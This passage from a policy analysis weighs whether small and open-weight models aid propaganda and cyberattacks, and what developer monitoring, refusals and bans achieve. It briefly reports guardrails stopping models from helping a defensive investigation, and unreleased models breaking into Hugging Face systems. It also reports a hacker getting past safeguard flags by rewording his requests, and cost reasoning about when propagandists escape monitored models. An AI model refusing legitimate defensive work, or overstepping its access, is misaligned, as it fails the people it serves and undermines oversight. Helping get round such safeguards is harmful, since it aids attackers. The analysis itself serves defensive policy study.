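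These results suggest that a small model could also be persuasive. AI's advantage came from its ability to produce many claims quickly, and small models usually write faster than large ones on the same hardware. A small model may have fewer relevant facts to draw on, but its errors won't make it less persuasive to listeners who can't recognise false claims. This is an inference, because the study tested only leading commercial models and did not compare sizes.

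Training a small model for one purpose can also compensate for its size. Noels and colleagues describe work in which Coppolillo and others fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, to maximise engagement. It then beat Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o at writing content that spread through a simulated social network. The simulation used data from the Brexit referendum, but it doesn't show that real people would share the posts or be persuaded by them. Still, a propagandist trying to reach more people may find a model that writes shareable posts more useful than one that can win a ten-minute argument.

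In other studies in the same survey, larger models did better. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gave more persuasive reasons than the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. In another experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model was worse than larger ones at making its language more or less persuasive when told to. A small general-purpose model is therefore a poor substitute for a larger one if the operator does no extra training, selection or editing.

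### What paid surveys leave out

Participants in these experiments agreed to take part, received money and gave the message their attention. Voters targeted by a covert campaign have agreed to nothing and may scroll past in a second. The total effect depends on how many of them stop:

total change in opinion = people contacted × share who engage × average change per person

Suppose the contractor messages 100,000 voters, and 1% stay for a conversation that moves them 9 points on average. Ten times the training compute would raise the average to about 10.6 points and the total shift by 18%. Getting 2% of voters to stay would double the total shift. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness in mass persuasion because it usually varies far more. People who think distribution limits disinformation are unimpressed by small gains in writing for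 the same reason.

An earlier study by Chen and others, which Noels and colleagues summarise, found chatbots about as persuasive per person as video advertisements, but the cost of getting voters to talk to them made chatbots harder to use at scale. Conversation may not always justify that cost. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that interacting with an AI, or receiving a message tailored to the reader, was more persuasive than one generic message.

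Most of the effect also fades. In a follow-up to the debater experiment five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the extra 1.59 points from a tenfold increase in compute faded by the same proportion, about 0.2 would remain. A campaign shortly before a vote would lose less of its effect, and repeating the message might reduce the loss further, but the experiment did not test repeated exposure.

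Surveys of opinion change can also miss what a campaign is trying to achieve. Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times* points out that Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran the 2016 operation on American social media, aimed to entrench people's attitudes and divide them further. A participant who already opposed the trade agreement and came away angrier might give the same answer before and after. These surveys also cannot measure whether a large volume of posts makes people give up on the news.

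The main opinion experiments also did not test disinformation itself. They asked people about policies on which reasonable people disagree, and the models could argue using true claims. Persuading someone that an invented event happened is a different task. The GPT-2 surveys come closer because readers judged invented news, but they cover only three old models and one story about North Korea.

### Where size may still matter

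The finding about coherence suggests that a larger model could still have a clear advantage on tasks that small models cannot yet do reliably, such as writing in languages with little training text. All of these experiments took place in the United States or Britain, and the models wrote in English. If the contractor's target voters speak a language in which a small model still makes obvious mistakes, a larger model could be several points more persuasive, as it was in English when many small models drifted off the subject. The contractor could instead fine-tune a small model on local newspapers, if enough of them are available online.

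No experiment described here shows how model size affects persuasion over long relationships. The conversations in the recent experiments lasted roughly 10 to 15 minutes. An AI agent that spends three months in a gardening group has to keep track of what it told each member, keep its invented life consistent and choose the right moment to mention the trade agreement. A small model could keep its notes in a database, but it would still have to select the relevant ones and work out how to use them.

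The largest difference may be in running accounts without supervision. In 2019 Solaiman and colleagues judged that it was still difficult to get consistently convincing messages from a language model without significant human oversight. Models have improved enormously since then, but an unsupervised agent still has nobody to catch its mistakes, and a single bad one can expose an account. If each action has an independent chance p of going well, the chance of getting through n actions without a serious mistake is

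pⁿ

If a model is 99% reliable on each action, an account it runs has a 13% chance of getting through 200 actions without a failure. With a model that is 99.9% reliable, the chance is 82%. A contractor who approves every post would hardly notice the difference, but one who lets the model run 1,000 accounts unsupervised would lose about 870 of them at 99% reliability and about 180 at 99.9%.

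## Whether access controls change what propagandists do

A developer that hosts its model can watch for propaganda and ban the people producing it, which is the main attraction of structured access. A banned propagandist can open another account, switch to an open-weight model or go back to paying writers, so the ban's effect depends on how much worse those options are. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), Micah Musser, a researcher at Georgetown University, tried to estimate the difference in cost. Musser modelled only the cost of writing short social media posts, not the cost of running accounts or finding an audience.

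### The cost of a usable post

In Musser's model, a propagandist can pay people either to write posts or to check a language model's drafts and publish the good ones. The cost depends on seven quantities.

| Term | Meaning | Range Musser considered | Worked case |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | Hourly wage | $1.41–$9.53 | $5 |
| L | Posts a person can write in an hour | 5–25 | 12 |
| α | How many times faster a person can obtain and review a draft than write a post | 2–10 | 5 |
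| p | Usable-output rate | 0–100% | 90% for a closed model, 80% for an open one |
| IC | Cost of running the model for one draft | $0.0006–$0.024 | $0.01 |
| λ | Chance that any one draft leads the developer to detect the misuse | Varied | Calculated below |
| P | Cost to the propagandist of each detection | Half an hour's to two hours' wages | $6.25 |

The figures for wages and output come from job advertisements and press reports about Russian "troll factories". One factory, Cyber Front Z, expected staff to write 200 comments per shift. The range for α comes from studies of programmers using AI, because nobody had published a measurement for propagandists.

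A human-written post costs w ÷ L. Someone who reviews drafts gets through αL of them in an hour, so each draft costs w ÷ (αL) in wages, plus IC. Since only a share p of the drafts are usable, each published post takes 1 ÷ p drafts on average:

cost of a model-written post = (w ÷ (αL) + IC) ÷ p

The model becomes worth using when this cost falls below w ÷ L, which happens at

break-even p = 1 ÷ α + IC × L ÷ w

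In the worked example, a human-written post costs 41.7 cents and reviewing a model's draft costs 9.3 cents, so using the model saves money once more than 22.4% of its drafts are usable. Musser ran the calculation with 10,000 random combinations of inputs and got an average break-even rate of 25%, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. Most of that uncertainty comes from α, the speed of reviewing relative to writing. If reviewing is only twice as fast as writing, at least half the drafts must be usable for the model to save money.

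Even old models probably meet this threshold. Musser cites an experiment in which researchers had GPT-3 write 18 propaganda articles and judged only two irrelevant to the intended argument, a success rate of 89% by a lenient standard. Musser estimated that a propagandist using a model that is right 75% of the time would save about $3 million over 10 million posts, with an interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million. A few governments operate on this scale. Musser estimated from the size of Twitter's published data files that networks linked to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets by the end of 2021.

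### When a propagandist leaves a monitored model

Musser assumes that a detected user loses an account and spends some time setting up another. Every draft from a monitored model therefore has an extra expected cost of Pλ. If p1 is the usable-output rate of the monitored model and p2 that of the best open one, the propagandist saves money by staying with the monitored model as long as

(w ÷ (αL) + IC + Pλ) ÷ p1 < (w ÷ (αL) + IC) ÷ p2

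which simplifies to

Pλ < (w ÷ (αL) + IC) × (p1 − p2) ÷ p2

The left side is the expected cost of detection per draft, and the right side is what the better model saves in reviewing and running costs.

In the worked case, the right side is 9.3 cents × 0.125, or about 1.2 cents. Each detection costs the propagandist $6.25, the wages for 75 minutes of work, so the propagandist should switch to the open model once the developer detects more than about 0.19% of drafts, or roughly one in 540. At that rate, someone reviewing 60 drafts an hour would lose an account about every nine hours.

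Producing 10 million posts would cost a propagandist $1.04 million with the monitored model if the developer never banned anyone, $1.17 million with the open model and $4.17 million with human writers. Monitoring can therefore add at most about $130,000 to the propagandist's costs, because beyond that point the open model is cheaper. If human writers were the only alternative, monitoring could add up to $3.1 million, but the developer would have to detect about 4.5% of drafts to add that much.

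Tougher penalties do not raise the limit. If identity checks made each new account ten times as expensive, the propagandist would leave at one detection in about 5,400 drafts instead of 540, but switching would still cost $130,000. The quality of the open model matters far more:

| Usable-output rate of the best open model | Cheapest unmonitored way to get 10 million posts | Most that monitoring can add | Detection rate at which the propagandist leaves |
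|---|---|---|---|
| 22% or less | Human writers, $4.17 million | $3.13 million | 4.5% |
| 40% | Open model, $2.33 million | $1.30 million | 1.9% |
| 60% | Open model, $1.56 million | $520,000 | 0.75% |
| 80% | Open model, $1.17 million | $130,000 | 0.19% |
| 90% | Open model, $1.04 million | Nothing | Any |

A small open model has no effect on these costs unless it passes the break-even point, at which about 22% of its drafts are usable. If it were the only open model available and 60% of its drafts were usable, its release would remove more than four-fifths of the cost that monitoring could otherwise impose. Given how persuasive small models have been in experiments, many could probably write a usable short post in English. But if a model with 80% usable drafts is already public, releasing one with 60% changes nothing unless the new model does better in a language the contractor needs.

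Musser's estimates of the limit do not all agree. Musser estimates that monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million posts if both models are usable more than half the time and the open one is 90% as good as the closed one, which fits the formula. For usability rates of 75% and 70%, however, Musser reports $740,000, with an interval reaching $3.0 million. The formula gives at most about $930,000 across Musser's ranges of values, and about $100,000 on average. The $740,000 figure therefore understates the case that open models undercut monitoring.

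Small campaigns have less reason to switch to an open model if it costs money to set up. Suppose the contractor campaigning against the trade agreement needs only 10,000 posts and must spend $600 fine-tuning an open model. The monitored model would cost $1,037 without bans and the open one $1,767, so the contractor would tolerate detection of about 1% of drafts before switching. Musser estimated that, with equally good models and a detection rate of 0.1%, paying the $600 becomes worthwhile after about 130,000 posts.

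Training a model from scratch saves propagandists money only at a vast scale. Musser found that a perfectly reliable model costing $4.6 million to train, roughly the cost of GPT-3, would need to produce about 410 million posts before it became cheaper than a fine-tuned open model. One study put the Chinese government's output at 448 million comments a year, but many separate officials write them, so no single office would recover the cost. Governments may want their own models for other reasons, but saving money on propaganda is a poor reason to build one while good open models exist.

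### What has changed since 2023

Drafts have become much cheaper. Musser used GPT-4's price of $60 per million tokens, while Z.AI's GLM-5.2 costs $4.40, or less than 0.02 cents for a 40-token post. This makes little difference because wages were already most of the cost. With nearly free drafts, the limit in the worked case falls from $130,000 to about $116,000.

The quality gap has probably narrowed more. Open models are now only months behind closed ones on general tests, and writing a 40-token post is easy. If 90% of the closed model's drafts and 89% of the open model's were usable, monitoring could add only about $12,000 to the cost of 10 million posts. A closed model may be worse for propaganda, because it refuses some requests. If it refused a quarter of them, and each refusal wasted as much time as a bad draft, its share of usable outputs would fall from 90% to under 68%. The open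 model with 80% usable drafts would then be cheaper, even if the closed model's developer never banned anybody.

Setting up an open model has become easier too. The contractor can now pay an independent host by the token and may not need to fine-tune anything, which removes most of the $600 cost that led a small campaign to accept monitoring. The host could also monitor its customers, but they can switch hosts or download the weights.

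The model also assumes that a person reads every draft. The officials and researchers who described the Iranian and Chinese campaigns in September 2026 said AI agents had already handled nearly the entire process in some campaigns. Without reviewers, the wage term disappears and bad drafts cost almost nothing to generate. At 0.02 cents per draft, one detection in 250,000 would be enough to make the propagandist in the worked case choose the open model. But the bad drafts would also be published, and some may expose the operation, a risk that Musser's formula leaves out.

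It also treats detection as a delay of an hour or two. A developer can now pass what it finds to social media platforms and governments, which may take down the whole network. If each detection destroyed $50,000 worth of accounts and websites, a propagandist who expected three detections over 10 million posts would save money by paying the extra $130,000 to use the open model.

This assumes that propagandists try to minimise costs, which Musser doubted. Russian operations were slow to adopt deepfakes despite years of predictions, and Musser suggested that ease of use might influence propagandists more than improved capabilities. A government office whose budget depends on its headcount might not want to save labour.

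### CopyCop's own servers

A Russian network called CopyCop appears to have made the switch that Musser's model predicts. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counted more than 300 websites that the network set up that year. Most posed as local news outlets in countries such as the United States, France and Germany, and a few posed as a fact-checking organisation publishing in languages including Turkish and Swahili. The security company attributed the sites to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, with support from a Moscow think tank and Russian military intelligence. Military intelligence reportedly helped pay for the servers that ran the language models.

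Recorded Future judged it very likely that CopyCop ran uncensored models on its own servers. In March 2025, a login page for Open WebUI, a program for chatting with self-hosted models, appeared on a web address linked to Dougan. A French television interview showed a script that used Ollama, software for running models locally. Dougan also told French media that the network did not rely on commercial services. At a meeting in Moscow that January, he had mentioned an uncensored version of Meta's Llama and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to use in fine-tuning Western models.

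The evidence about the model's size is weaker. One fake American news site published text from the model that gave its knowledge cutoff as January 2023. Recorded Future thought the closest match was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama with a March 2023 cutoff, but acknowledged that the cutoff dates models give can be wrong. It named two likely candidates, partly because they were the most popular uncensored versions on Hugging Face and on Ollama's model registry.

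The investigators chose the candidate models partly by popularity, so the case cannot show that attackers prefer popular models. An obscure variant of the same Llama model, with forty downloads, could have left the same traces. CopyCop is good evidence that a propagandist will host an open model and reasonable evidence that a small one can be enough, but it provides almost no evidence about whether obscurity protects a model from misuse.

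The passage about January 2023 was one of several examples of leftover text. An article about a supposed Russian plan to attack Ukraine ended with the model's notes on its own rewriting, including "the tone is objective and factual". Another page contained a request for more context instead of an article. The operators had asked for the text in JSON, a format that software can process, and the model had trouble producing it. Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's refusals can also make it worse at following instructions.

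CopyCop evidently published these pages without anyone reading them, so unusable drafts went online with the rest. The mistakes showed investigators how the network wrote its articles, but investigators found and connected the sites largely through shared servers and registration details. Hiding the servers would have been harder than deleting the leftover text, which a careful editor could have done in seconds.

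The mistakes may have done little damage, because most of the articles were filler. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own fabricated stories or attracted mentions on social media. The others republished rewritten news. CopyCop did more damage with deepfakes, forged documents and interviews with fake whistleblowers, which sympathetic influencers spread. Recorded Future reported that this material regularly attracted a lot of genuine engagement. An 8-billion-parameter model can write filler, but this does not show that it could have produced the stories people shared.

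Dougan said he wanted different models because Western ones were biased against Russian views. In Musser's terms, the closed models had a low usable-output rate for this job, regardless of the chance of a ban. If Dougan's account is accurate, the developers' safeguards affected CopyCop's choice of tool. They did not stop the network from expanding to more than 300 sites.

### Two operations that stayed on ChatGPT

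Other propagandists continued to use a monitored service, even for work that could expose them. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation in Latin America, which the company called Dark Clark, and an Iranian one, Bogus Bylines. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Russian operators got around OpenAI's ban on access from Russia with virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location.

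KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* reported that Dark Clark had the widest reach of any influence operation OpenAI had come across. OpenAI rated it Category 5, the second-highest level on a scale researchers use to measure impact. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, it was the first operation at that level that OpenAI had disrupted, and the rating reflected evidence that politicians in several countries had responded to it.

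Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* describes one of those responses, which began with an email. The operators posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to the operators' reports, some schools complied and sent back photographs. Peruvian and Polish media then published articles about the events, and a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from the country. Almost any language model could have written the email, and the operation worked because schools believed it and journalists reported on the events.

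The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material, although they did generate some fakes, including supposedly leaked documents. They also ran a think tank, the Social Research Center, whose Latin American staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, and much of this material appeared to be the employees' own research rather than AI-generated text (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

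A social media platform would have had trouble identifying the centre as fake, because real people had done much of the work. The reports exposed it because the operators discussed salaries, hiring and firing in them, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian newspaper article based on NBC News reporting. OpenAI concluded that the Russians probably controlled the centre rather than just working for it or observing it.

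However, reports to a superior are not reliable evidence of success. The operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. OpenAI confirmed that the articles about the Peruvian schools existed, but it could not corroborate all the operators' claims.

The Iranian operation relied more on AI for its writing. It used ChatGPT to refine articles attributed to seven invented journalists and to write emails pitching the articles to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that the AI had helped the operators write authentic-sounding language, which a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to do a few years earlier.

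The same operation also generated social media comments, which typically got fewer than a hundred likes, views or replies, many of them from its own accounts. The articles, which OpenAI rated Category 4, reached people through outlets that already had readers, an advantage the comments lacked.

If OpenAI's models had helped with the articles from the start, the operation continued for about 15 months despite monitoring. The ban may have been a real inconvenience, since these operators most needed polished English. But many open models can now polish an English article, and editors who accepted articles from one fake journalist might accept them from another.

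### What happens after a refusal or a ban

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) provides the best evidence of what propagandists do when a closed model refuses their requests. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later returned to have ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The reports described a much larger effort that had at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models, mainly Chinese ones, running on its own computers.

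The refusal apparently led the organisation to use a different tool but not to call off the attack. It may still have delayed the campaign or made it less effective, but the status reports alone could not establish that, because nobody knows what ChatGPT's version of the plan would have achieved. An organisation with hundreds of staff was unlikely to give up because one chatbot refused to help, but a refusal might have more effect on an amateur with no colleagues and no other plan.

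Bans do not always last, either. OpenAI exposed a Russian operation called Stop News in October 2024, and a year later OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reported that it had returned. It was also using other companies' AI tools to make videos. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described this mixing of models as increasingly common. The operation's return suggests that whoever was funding it still thought it was worth continuing after the ban.

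Using several models makes bans less effective, because a propagandist banned from one can keep using the others. It can also help investigators if one of the models belongs to a company that monitors its users. In early 2025 OpenAI found that one account had generated both social media comments attacking a Chinese dissident and Spanish-language articles criticising the United States that Latin American news outlets published. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said the company could not have connected the two without seeing how the operator used its model, according to Fox News' *China, Iran-based threat actors have found new ways*.

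Monitoring therefore has a benefit that Musser's model leaves out. A ban may cost the propagandist a few dollars, but the information OpenAI gathers before the ban can expose a front organisation or connect accounts on several platforms. OpenAI can collect that information only while propagandists use its service. If it detects them more often, or publishes more about how it did so, some will move to models it cannot monitor.

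### Which operations become public

Developers of closed models can report only on their own users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI is one AI company among many. When someone uses an open model privately, investigators usually have to rely on mistakes in the published text, traces on servers or the operator's own statements. In CopyCop's case, they had all three. A more careful operator could leave posts that look human-written.

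Published cases will therefore overstate the share of misuse that involves closed models. Let c be the share of operations that use closed models, and let d and e be the chances that investigators identify the model when it is closed or open:

closed models' share of known cases = cd ÷ (cd + (1 − c)e)

Suppose 30% of propaganda operations use closed models and the rest use open ones. If investigators identify half of the closed-model operations but only 5% of the open-model ones, closed models will account for 81% of known cases. Someone who counted press reports could conclude that propagandists overwhelmingly prefer closed models such as ChatGPT, when most use open ones. These figures are invented, but known cases will overrepresent closed models whenever operations that use them are easier to identify.

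The same problem affects conclusions about what propagandists use AI for. OpenAI saw the Russian operators writing reports far more often than propaganda, but it saw only what they did with its own models. They could have used an open model for the fake material and ChatGPT for office work. The staff-written articles show that people did a lot of the visible work, but nobody has published a full account of the tools used for the rest.

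Known cases also over-represent careless operators. A propagandist who describes a front organisation's payroll to an American chatbot is easier to catch than one who asks only for neutral translations. Linvill suggested that the Russian operators were trying to save effort and that this helped get them caught. Their habits may not be typical of operators who have avoided detection.

Investigators at companies such as Recorded Future see a different selection of operations from OpenAI. They start from public websites and accounts, so they can find operations whatever model was used, but they will often be unable to identify the model. CopyCop stands out because its operators left the model's remarks in published articles and one of them talked to journalists. Adding CopyCop to the cases in OpenAI's reports gives a wider view, but not a representative sample.

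Researchers could get better evidence by following known accounts after a ban. Suppose OpenAI bans a group that is running 200 accounts on X, and X leaves the accounts alone for a month. If the posts stop, the group probably depended on ChatGPT. If they continue at the same rate and attract as much attention, the ban changed little. A drop in quality or a switch to copied text would suggest that whatever replaced ChatGPT was worse. Researchers would need many such cases, and X would have to let known propaganda continue while they watched. OpenAI and the platforms could avoid this by studying past cases in which the ban came weeks before the takedown.

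## Whether the answer changes for cyberattack, biology and sexual imagery

Withholding a text generator does little against disinformation, partly because weaker models can already write usable posts and partly because platforms have no patch to install during the delay. Withholding a model does more against cyberattack, because a stronger model helps a hacker a lot against well-defended software, and the software's makers can use the delay to repair it. In biology, a small specialised model may be hazardous, and defences can take years to build. Secrecy and small size protect least against harmful sexual imagery, because small image models have been public since 2022 and a single picture can do harm.

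### How far open models lag in hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of leading models since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

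The lower figure comes from 70 separate tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in programs. The easiest tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest usually require an expert with at least ten years of it. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the full set as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. The one AISI describes in detail has 32 steps, involves about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the newest closed models nearly completed the attack.

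A long attack magnifies small differences in reliability. If one model gets each step right 95% of the time and another 90%, they look similar on single tasks, but the first would complete all 32 steps in about 19% of attempts and the second in about 3%. But AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because the test used only a few simulated networks. AISI also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. Nobody was defending the networks, so success there does not guarantee success against a company with a security team.

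In October, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, gave a longer estimate for Epoch AI. They used an index that combines results from many hacking tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list the scores:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Weights public? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | No | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Yes | 160 |
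| GPT-5.5 | April | No | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April, to selected partners | No | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Later in the year | No | 171 |

Some of these scores come from only a few tests, and Mantell and Stewart advise caution with them.

The October figure does not show that open models fell further behind after July. AISI counted the months between one model's release and another's, while Epoch AI counted back from October, about two months after Z.AI announced GLM-5.3. Counting from the announcement would give roughly five months, which is within AISI's range. The safety research firm Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. All three estimates are longer than the three or four months that analysts measure for general ability.

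Lyptus also found that the length of hacking task the best models can finish in half of their attempts had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The best open model was also 5.7 months behind the best closed one, so it could handle tasks half as long. But an attacker can make up some of the difference by running a model for longer. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed model, process ten million tokens instead of two million, it could finish tasks of 10.5 hours instead of 3.1. If open models respond similarly, spending five times as much to run one would more than offset the lag. Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model and $46 with GLM-5.2.

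### How large a model a hacker needs

The open models closest to the frontier are large. GLM-5.2 has 750 billion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, and GLM-5.3 has 320 billion, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, GLM-5.3's weights alone would take up 160 gigabytes, many times the memory of a gaming graphics card, though an attacker could rent the hardware. GLM-5.3 is also better at hacking than GLM-5.2 at less than half the size, so parameter count is a poor guide to what next year's models will be able to do.

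Ordinary hacking needs much less. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a man who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Investigators at OALABS Research obtained his working files and found that he had often given only vague instructions and let the model do the technical work. He also carelessly edited his own CV on a server he was using for the attacks.

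Uren argues that the same man could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open model running on his own computer. Nobody tested this, but the closed models' safeguards had done little to stop him. They flagged ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and he got past those by rewording his requests. A security consultant hired to test a company's defences asks for much the same help as a criminal, so to tell them apart the developer would have to know who is asking and why.

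### What defenders did with Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* later judged it to be about seven months ahead of the trend on hacking tests, which mostly measure the ability to turn flaws into attacks. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing but did not release the model to the public. Its reason, quoted in Willison (2026), was that such abilities would soon spread "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely".

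The first partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI*. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, so that one repair would protect many people. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more.

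The partners very quickly found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

Repairing the flaws was much slower, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and published how far the work had got:

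| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Known to be repaired | 75 |

The 530 reported flaws include some that nobody had checked, because some maintainers asked to receive them directly. Others asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to repair.

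Anthropic expected to confirm nearly 3,900 serious flaws from this scan. If maintainers had kept repairing 75 every six weeks, they would have repaired about 250, or 6%, by late August, when Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3. The real figure was probably higher, because the May count missed some repairs and many reports were then only a few weeks old. Even so, the maintainers' time limited what the head start could achieve, and a longer delay would have helped more if somebody had also paid for more maintainers.

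Companies that repaired their own code moved faster. Anthropic's customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These flaws may have been less serious than the ones Mythos Preview found, but the patches show that defenders could fix many flaws without access to a restricted model.

### Whether open models made the restriction pointless

Uren wrote in June 2026 that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors was "an unwinnable battle". He wanted governments to put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing computer systems, to prepare for a world where everyone has a model like Mythos on a desk at home.

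In June, open-weight models had not yet caught up with Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos Preview, at cyberattack. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, then probably the best open-weight model, on turning known flaws in the software that runs Chrome's web pages into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Anthropic's restriction was therefore still keeping a considerable ability out of general circulation.

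GLM-5.3 removed most of that advantage two months later. Z.AI announced the model on 14 August but delayed releasing the weights by two weeks so that selected security partners could test it first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Maintainers took about two weeks, on average, to repair a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found, so the delay leaves almost no time for users to install the repair.

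Writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived about five months after its announcement. Epoch AI's index puts GLM-5.3 five points lower than Mythos Preview, so it may not fully match it. Fasano and colleagues also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has an interest in this comparison. The comparison matters less than it seems, because anyone with the weights can remove GLM-5.3's safeguards.

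In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued more boldly that the world would have been more or less "fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. His reasoning was that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month and little had changed. A run of critical flaws in widely used software and more reported hacks followed. On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period, but he largely stood by the view that such a leak would have sped up existing trends without causing a disaster.

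The absence of a disaster in the month after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence about what a similar release would have done in April. By late August, the makers of major operating systems, browsers and cloud services had spent more than four months repairing flaws that Mythos Preview had found. An attacker in April would have faced software without those repairs. The lack of disaster could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the head start worked, and there is not enough public evidence to tell which. Lambert does have a good reason to doubt that there would be a sudden disaster, because a working exploit is only one part of an attack. In Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox, the attacker would still have had to get somebody to visit a hostile website.

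### The attacks of autumn 2026

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using automated tools meant for testing a client's defences against other people's systems. They ran the tools on cheap open models or on other models they had bought access to from illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Some attacks broke into systems or disabled services.

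The attackers used no new flaws. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* explains that they mostly exploited simple weaknesses that organisations had neglected for years and that software can now find in minutes. The NCSC considers basic security practice more important than before. Restricting Mythos Preview would have made little difference to attacks like these, since much weaker models are enough. However, the NCSC can describe only the incidents it knows about, and a skilled group with a new exploit would try hard to avoid detection.

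Even when the weights stay private, people can get around restrictions by buying resold access. A developer that discovers a reseller can still close its accounts, which would cut off all its customers at once, but nobody can do this to people running an open model.

Well-funded attackers save effort with open models too. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers have been adapting and retraining open models to suit their intelligence needs instead of developing their own. That weakens a common argument for publication, that governments could build whatever a developer withholds, because even if Russia could do so, its hackers evidently found it easier to start from existing weights.

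Open models also help defend against cyberattacks, more clearly than they help against disinformation. When OpenAI's unreleased models broke into systems at Hugging Face, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2 because guardrails had prevented American models from helping. Z.AI says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and it offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risk, calls this overstated because hospitals can't adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change tactics in a week.

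### Small specialised models in biology

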